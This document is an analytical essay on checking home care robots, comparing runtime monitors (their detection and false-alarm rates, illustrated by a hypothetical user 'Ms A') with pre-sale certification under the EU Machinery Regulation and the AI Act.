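A monitor can partly compensate for uncertainty by comparing what the robot is doing with what it should be doing. In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024) did this for a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot with a laser scanner. They used a digital twin, a working model of the robot that runs on another computer and receives live data from the robot.

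The monitor has three rules. The robot's braking distance must not exceed its distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. Its actual speed must stay close to the speed its wheels should produce. If a single laser reading differs sharply from both of its neighbours, the robot should treat it as dust or a fault rather than an obstacle.

The researchers tested only the speed rule, by driving the robot over a yoga mat with objects hidden underneath. Without the monitor, the robot got stuck on a small bump for about two and a half minutes, came free when its programmed speed rose, then got stuck again until the end of the run. The monitor raised the commanded speed whenever the robot lagged, which got it over the same bump and two later obstacles.

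The mean squared difference between the actual and expected speeds fell by 41 per cent, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Squaring exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The typical difference, found by taking the square root, fell by 23 per cent, from about 4.1 to 3.2 centimetres per second.

The twin worked without any information about what was under the mat, which is a great advantage where nobody can list the obstacles beforehand. But its response was suited to only one kind of cause. If Ms A's robot slows down because it has hit the edge of a rug, extra power may help. If it has hit her foot, extra power could injure her, and the speed readings could look the same in both cases.

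The laser rule carries a similar risk. The scanner takes one reading per degree, so at a distance of 2 metres its beams are about 3.5 centimetres apart. A walking stick 2 centimetres thick would appear in one reading at most, and under the rule the robot would ignore it as dust. At half a metre the beams are less than a centimetre apart, and the stick would appear in at least two readings. That may be early enough for a slow robot with good brakes to stop, but the maker would have to check.

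Betzer and colleagues also had to choose carefully how to measure the robot's actual speed. One mapping method used wheel rotation, so it reported movement even when the wheels were slipping and the robot was standing still. This was the error the monitor was supposed to find, so they switched to a method that relied only on the laser.

### Why checking again may not help

A violation often lasts long enough for a monitor to check it several times. Qin and colleagues use this to explain why their watcher did slightly better than its average sensitivity. If each check notices the violation with probability *s*, and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* checks notices it is

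1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If each check has a sensitivity of 0.6 and errors are independent between checks, three checks would catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6 per cent of violations. But the errors may not be independent. If the robot's map puts the bedroom door in the wrong place, for example, the monitor will make the same mistake on every check.

Suppose one violation in five falls in such a blind spot, and the monitor notices each of the others with probability 0.75 on any check. A single check still catches 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent overall. Further checks help much less than the formula predicts:

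| Number of checks | Caught if all misses are independent | Caught if one violation in five is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80.0% |

The second monitor cannot get above 80 per cent, however many checks it makes. The monitor in the cup task had this kind of blind spot, since it missed all four attempts that failed on the first cup.

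Repeating a check before raising an alarm also takes time. If the monitor checks once a second and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, the robot can be a metre inside the bedroom by the third check. An alarm at that point comes after the violation, which the monitor could have prevented only at the first check.

Adding a second detector that works differently is usually more useful than running the same one again. *Physical AI* reports an evaluation, in simulation and on real robots, in which two detectors together found 18 per cent more failures than either found alone. In Ms A's bedroom, adding a door sensor would probably help more than running the same camera software ten times as often.

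### False alarms and the harm that stopping can do

Frequent checks create more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a monitor decides once a second whether to stop the robot, and wrongly decides to stop it in 0.1 per cent of cases. Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms is

28,800 × 0.001 = 28.8

or about 29, one every 17 minutes. A monitor that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would be exasperating to live with. If it decided ten times a second with the same error rate, there would be about 288 false alarms. In practice they may come in runs, for example when sunlight hits the hallway floor, so the robot might make fewer but longer stops.

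The maker could require two alarms in a row before the robot stops. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every 35 eight-hour days. But sunlight lasts more than a second, so false alarms probably wouldn't be independent. The robot would also stop a second later for a real violation, and with a sensitivity of 0.6, the chance of detecting the violation on two given checks in a row would be only 0.36.

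Suppose the robot attempts one real violation in eight hours, and the monitor catches 60 per cent of such attempts. Over those eight hours, the monitor makes an average of 0.6 useful stops and 28.8 needless ones, so about 2 per cent of its stops are useful. If Ms A has to restart the robot after each stop, she will soon learn to restart it without looking around.

A needless stop can also hurt someone. If a robot stops halfway through helping a person out of a chair, it may leave them half standing, with their weight on an arm that no longer moves. Someone may trip over a robot that halts in a dark hallway, and one that halts while carrying medicine delays the dose. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that robots often cannot pause safely unless the system preserves the state of the task. Their layer halts all actions if it crashes, and they accept that this cautious default could cause failures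 when time is short.

With these numbers, there are 48 needless stops for every useful one. Even if a useful stop prevents all the harm of a violation, stopping makes sense only if a needless stop does, on average, less than 1/48 as much harm as the violation. That is probably true when an empty-handed robot pauses outside a bedroom, but probably not when a robot is supporting a person's weight. In that case the monitor needs a better response, such as finishing the lift slowly or lowering the person back into the chair. A verified fallback controller can do this if it can detect what the robot is holding.

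The right threshold therefore depends on the action. The maker can set a sensitive threshold for opening the bin, where a short delay does little harm and a mistake may be permanent, and a less sensitive one for a lift that is already under way. Choosing them requires analysing what stopping would do in each case, which belongs in the risk assessment before sale.

### Measurements that would settle the question

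Supporters of runtime monitoring and supporters of certification could settle part of their disagreement by measuring how well monitors perform. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations include missed failures, false alarms, the time between an alarm and the failure, and the burden of intervening. For a home robot, researchers would want these figures per hour of ordinary use, because they could learn little from a rate per staged test about how often Ms A would have to restart hers.

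Intervening makes a monitor's alarms harder to check. If the monitor stops the robot outside the bedroom, nobody learns whether the robot would have gone in. The survey notes that an alarm is not false just because the intervention prevented the failure. The physical tests of *ReAP* avoided this problem by recording alarms without letting them change what the robot did.

In a field trial, researchers could put the same model of certified robot into 100 homes for ten weeks. The monitor would only record its alarms in some weeks and would also intervene in others. Force limits and other safety functions would stay on throughout, and the monitor would always block irreversible actions. Researchers could find misses and false alarms in the record-only weeks, then compare the two sets of weeks to see how many violations the monitor prevented and how much trouble its stops caused.

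To find what the monitor misses, researchers would have to check periods when it raised no alarm. Residents could report violations they noticed, and reviewers could examine a random sample of recordings, with the consent of everyone who appears in them. The researchers should count misses separately for places, objects and people, because an overall average could hide a high miss rate for one of them.

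If each robot attempted one violation a week, the trial would produce about 1,000 attempts, with about 500 in the silent weeks. If the attempts were independent, that would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 4 percentage points. Attempts in the same home will tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty would be larger. If the monitor prevented most entries into forbidden rooms and rarely caused a harmful stop, the case for requiring one would be strong. If it missed most mistakes about who owned an object, makers would do better to restrict which objects the robot may handle without asking.

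The researchers would learn much less from the trial about serious injuries. With robots working 12 hours a day, it would cover 84,000 hours. If nobody were hurt, the researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that injuries occurred less than about once in 28,000 hours. The function that slows the arm of Ms A's robot must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For dangers that rare, the evidence still has to come mainly from the design, the component data and tests before sale.

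## What the law requires of a robot in use, and what it leaves out

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires that machinery with self-evolving behaviour, such as a learning robot, not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Someone who favours certification could argue from this rule that certification already covers scope as well as safety. If Ms A's bedroom lies outside the defined space, a robot that goes in fails a legal requirement, and a separate check of her permission would add little.

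### Who defines the space

The Regulation doesn't specify who defines the task and movement space, but the surrounding provisions suggest that the maker does. The maker sets the limits of the machine in the risk assessment, before sale. If the machine is mobile and autonomous, its instructions must also specify the characteristics of its intended travel and working areas. For a care robot, the maker might write "level indoor floors in a dwelling, excluding stairs". Ms A's bedroom has a level indoor floor, so the robot would be within its defined space there even if she had told it to keep out.

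The same goes for the task. If the maker defines it as fetching, carrying and tidying objects of up to 2 kilograms, then putting the flatmate's letters in a drawer is within the task. Ms A sets her limits after the sale, for one flat, and can change them daily without giving a reason.

A maker could bring the two closer by defining the movement space as "the rooms that the user has enabled". The definition would then include Ms A's ban. This is probably the best argument that certification can cover scope. But makers don't have to do this, and a broad definition is easier to comply with. Even with the narrower definition, the requirement would probably not apply to an empty bedroom, where the robot endangers nobody's health.

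Ms A could only narrow the space. The Regulation forbids setting changes that could lead to a hazardous situation, so she may exclude her bedroom, but the design must stop her from adding a steep staircase to it. That seems right for a household robot, since her permission doesn't make the stairs safer.

The rule also prescribes a result and lets the maker choose the method. A maker could keep the robot in its space with a raised threshold that the wheels can't cross, a verified route planner or a runtime monitor. An assessor would examine the evidence for the chosen method before sale, but nobody has to check afterwards whether the robot in Ms A's flat stayed in its space.

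The rule's reach also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which industry representatives still regard as unsettled, according to IBF Solutions.

### Records for inspectors

Two of the Regulation's logging duties apply after sale. Self-evolving machinery must record data on how its safety software reaches decisions, and keep the data for one year. All machinery within the Regulation's scope must also log new versions of safety software and data about interventions, and keep the log for five years after each upload.

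Suppose the maker updates the robot's safety software on 1 March 2027, and on 1 June the robot's arm knocks Ms A over. An inspector who asks in January 2028 can obtain both the software record and the decision data. By September 2028 the robot may have deleted the decision data. The inspector could then still find out which software was running, but perhaps not why it failed to slow the arm.

Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provisions therefore give Ms A no right to read them. Ståhl and Romani complain that nobody could establish why their imagined forklift failed to brake, and the provisions only partly address this. If the braking system counts as self-evolving, a record should exist, but the driver and the safety representative could not use these provisions to demand it.

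If the robot throws away a letter, neither record has to include it, because deciding that paper is rubbish is not normally a safety decision. A monitor's trace could show every room the robot entered and every object it put in the bin, and Ms A could read it the same evening. A maker could use the same hardware for the inspectors' record and Ms A's, but the word "exclusively" suggests keeping the two separate.

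Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, might help Ms A more. It requires the robot to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If the list of forbidden rooms counts as configuration, the robot would have to keep evidence if a visitor quietly removed the bedroom from the list. A maker could reply that the section covers only software that affects safety. The robot must also keep information about its installed safety software easily accessible, so she could at least check whether an update had arrived.

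Section 1.2.1 also requires that it be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its "inherent safety". This would cover a robot that had learned to swing its arm too fast, but not obviously one that had learned to straighten Ms A's duvet.

### Announcing an action and asking permission

The requirement closest to consent is in the section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". A care robot could comply by announcing that it is going into the bedroom to collect the washing. This would give Ms A a chance to object, but the robot would not have to wait for her answer.

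An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. This includes Ms A but not a flatmate who never uses the robot, so the robot need not tell the flatmate before tidying their letters. The duty to respond covers "people" in general and might apply if the flatmate shouts "leave those alone". However, the section's stated aim is to reduce stress and fatigue for operators, so a court or authority could read the duty narrowly.

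A visitor may get more practical help from the emergency stop, which the European Union's Regulation requires on most machinery. Anyone within reach can press it, even if they aren't in a consent record, and releasing it must not restart the machine. It gives someone who doesn't want a robot arm near her a crude but effective way to refuse, but she can't use it to make a narrower refusal, such as letting the robot clear her plate but not her letters. The rules on stopping also don't apply to the robot's travelling, which has its own braking requirements.

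If makers design several machines to work together, the stop controls must be able to stop all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. This would help Ms A if her care robot and kitchen robot were lifting a table together, but it wouldn't make her "stop" reach a waste robot that was carrying off a yoghurt, because that isn't dangerous.

### Watching a robot from a distance

The Regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely in its area without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Ms A's robot could not do its job in a fenced-off kitchen, so it needs detectors. A detector that stops the robot near a person is a runtime check of a safety condition, so the law does require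 some checking during use.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive alerts remotely and order the machine to stop, start or move to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. The supervisor may give those orders only when they can see, directly or indirectly, where the machine is moving and working.

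A warehouse robot's supervisor might sit in a control room. If the robot is in Ms A's flat, the rule could mean that an employee of the maker watches live video of her kitchen and her flatmate. The safety requirement would then create a new need for consent. Ms A might be able to supervise the robot herself from her phone, and a maker could argue that a small, slow robot doesn't need a supervisor.

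A remote worker who guides a robot through a chore, as 1X's operators can with NEO, does more than these limited orders allow. If the Regulation covers the robot, such sessions would presumably come under its rules for remote-controlled machinery. Those rules require the machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The signal works in the same way as a lease on permission, which expires unless somebody renews it. Makers could extend it to consent by sending the signal only while Ms A still allows the session.

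### When a changed robot needs a new assessment

A robot can change a great deal after sale without needing new certification. The Regulation requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a physical or digital change that the maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require certain protective measures, such as new guards that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the duties of a manufacturer, except a non-professional who modifies a machine for personal use.

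| Change to the care robot | Is it a substantial modification? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Ms A forbids the robot to enter the bathroom | No, it creates no hazard | Nobody has to reassess the robot |
| The maker's planned update lets it open drawers | No, the maker planned it | The maker, which must keep its declaration of conformity up to date |
| A care provider fits a longer arm that the maker did not foresee, and the robot needs a heavier base to stay upright | Yes | The care provider, as the manufacturer |
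| Ms A fits the same arm for her own use | Yes | Nobody takes on a manufacturer's duties for the change |

The drawer update shows that this test is very different from asking Ms A to consent again. The maker considers whether opening drawers could trap a finger or tip the robot over, but Ms A may care more about the robot having access to what she keeps in them.

Makers' duties continue after sale. Where the risks justify it, they must test samples of machines already on the market and investigate the results. If a model does not conform, they must correct, withdraw or recall it. A model could be recalled for repeatedly bruising people's shins, but probably not for repeatedly entering bedrooms where it wasn't wanted.

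National governments may have some room to go further than the Regulation. They can set requirements to protect people who install or use machinery, but they cannot obstruct the sale of machines that comply with the Regulation for reasons it already covers. A national rule requiring care homes to record residents' refusals before using a robot therefore looks easier to defend than one requiring every robot sold to have a consent monitor.

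### How the AI Act's duties are to return

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A, while the laws in Section B are meant to incorporate matching requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that classifies it as high-risk.

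The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It will do this through delegated acts, which the Commission writes and which the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block. The new requirements must reflect several duties in the AI Act:

- *Logging* (Articles 12 and 19). The system records events automatically, and its provider keeps the logs under its control, generally for at least six months.
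- *Human oversight* (Article 14). People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which includes being able to stop it.
- *Post-market monitoring and incident reporting* (Articles 72 and 73). The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs after sale, and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

An assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly also lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation and quality management. None of these duties requires the kind of monitor that would stop Ms A's robot at her bedroom door. Even post-market monitoring concerns a product's performance over its lifetime, and a maker could do it by analysing monthly reports.

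The list leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI professionally. These include assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring its operation. If the delegated acts follow the list closely, the maker of Ms A's robot will have new duties, but the care provider that puts it in her flat may not.

The Commission must also fit duties from the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, into a machinery law about health and safety. The amendment calls for a level of protection "consistent with" that Act, but it is hard to see how a rule about privacy or discrimination would become a requirement for safe machinery.

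Even a complete transfer would probably leave out Ms A's permissions. Under the amendment, AI used solely for convenience, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The vision system that slows the arm near people is therefore a safety component, but a program that interprets "not the bedroom" normally wouldn't be.

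### What applies until August 2028

The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including those on movement space and logging, apply from 20 January 2027. Many industry position papers had called for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but in April 2026 the European Commission did not foresee one. The European standards bodies aimed to publish EN 50742, a standard for those provisions, in October 2026.

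For AI, makers may follow standards written for the AI Act until the Machinery Regulation has its own. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Regulation's health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had launched a proposal for the missing requirements, but no draft delegated act appears to be public as of early December 2026.

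Supporters of the move argue that it removes duplicated work. EUROGIP explains that a maker should no longer need one assessment of a safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them. Industry has welcomed the change, according to the Northern Ireland assessment. For a small company with one learned vision system, a single assessment could save a good deal of work without making the robot less safe.

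Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, reply, correctly, that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The amendment's recitals describe how companies can build the Act's risk management into their existing procedures. For products that stay in Section A, the amendment also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where the product law protects people at least as well. Lawmakers could have left machinery in Section A and used the same solution.

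The unions also argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. They want the Commission to act well before 2028, with a clear timetable and milestones, and to show how it will carry over each safeguard.

Their description of a "two-year limbo" is less convincing. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all the product laws in Annex I until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. A robot sold in late 2027 would therefore have lacked these protections even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Workers lose no protection from the move if the Commission delivers equivalent requirements on time. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements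 will not apply in the meantime, whereas in Section A they would have started automatically.

### Testing the table of legal gaps

Haklidir compares four EU laws against seven aspects of consent between robots, and marks each law as creating an explicit obligation, containing relevant provisions or having nothing that bears on the matter. The Machinery Regulation gets one explicit obligation, for physical irreversibility, and nothing for the other six. A close reading gives a more mixed result:

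| Aspect | Haklidir's finding for the Machinery Regulation | What the Regulation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Consent scope | Nothing | A limit on tasks and movement space, which the maker defines |
| Runtime verification | Nothing | Detection of people, remote supervision and records of safety decisions |
| Multiple agents | Nothing | Risk assessment and stop controls for machines designed to work together |
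| Re-consent | Nothing | A deliberate restart after a stoppage, with an exception for machines in automatic mode |
| Tracking of delegation | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Decay of consent over time | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Physical irreversibility | An explicit obligation | A duty to assess the severity of injuries |

By Haklidir's own definitions, the Regulation's entries for scope, runtime verification and multiple agents should be "relevant provisions". Haklidir gives the AI Act that mark for scope because of its transparency rules, and for runtime verification because of its post-market monitoring. A limit on where a robot may go bears on scope at least as directly as a transparency rule does. The Regulation never requires a robot to check consent, which is the table's subject, and the paper's broader conclusion still holds. But withholding the mark for that reason would remove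 the AI Act's marks too.

The mark for irreversibility looks too generous. Haklidir counts discarding an item as an irreversible action, but throwing away the only copy of a letter is not a hazard in the Regulation's sense. The Regulation mentions the reversibility of harm only among the criteria the Commission uses to decide which kinds of machinery need stricter assessment.

The AI Act column also needs updating for machinery. It relies on the Act's articles on risk management, transparency and human oversight, but since July those articles can apply to the maker of Ms A's robot only through the future delegated acts.

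### Data protection, liability and other countries

Haklidir regards the General Data Protection Regulation as the most developed legal model of consent, but it governs the robot's recordings, not its movement. It could still limit where some robots go. If Ms A withdraws consent to filming in the bedroom, and the company has no other legal ground for it, a robot that navigates by camera may have to stay out, while one that navigates by touch could still enter.

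Withdrawing consent would probably not erase the safety records, because a legal obligation to keep data does not depend on consent. The law also assigns duties to a data controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. Haklidir points out that the controller is hard to identify when several robots pass a task along and none controls the whole sequence.

The revised Product Liability Directive extends liability for defective products to software and AI. If a defect makes the arm knock Ms A over, she may be able to claim compensation, but if the robot only enters her empty bedroom, she has no injury or damage to claim for. Haklidir observes that the idea of a defect also fits poorly when several robots each misread an instruction slightly and no single malfunction causes the harm. Haklidir contrasts liability, which comes after the harm, with preventive checks. This contrast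 is a little too sharp, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them.

Haklidir finds similar gaps outside the EU. The United States regulates sector by sector and has no comprehensive framework for consent to AI. China's Personal Information Protection Law covers consent to data use but not the delegation of physical tasks between robots.

### Certification and runtime verification compared

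For a robot like Ms A's, the two kinds of check differ as follows:

| | Certification before sale | Runtime verification |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The design and documents of a model | The trace of one robot in one home |
| Timing | Before sale, and again after some changes to the design | While the robot works |
| Author of the limits | The maker, within legal requirements | Whoever writes the rules, which could be the maker for safety and Ms A for her permissions |
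| Evidence produced | Risk assessment, test results, declaration of conformity and sometimes a certificate | Verdicts and a log of observed events |
| Typical failure | The home differs from the conditions the maker foresaw | A rule is missing or wrong, or the monitor misses an event or reacts too late |
| Maturity | Established for machinery, with AI standards unfinished | Established for robot behaviour, with no reported implementation for consent |
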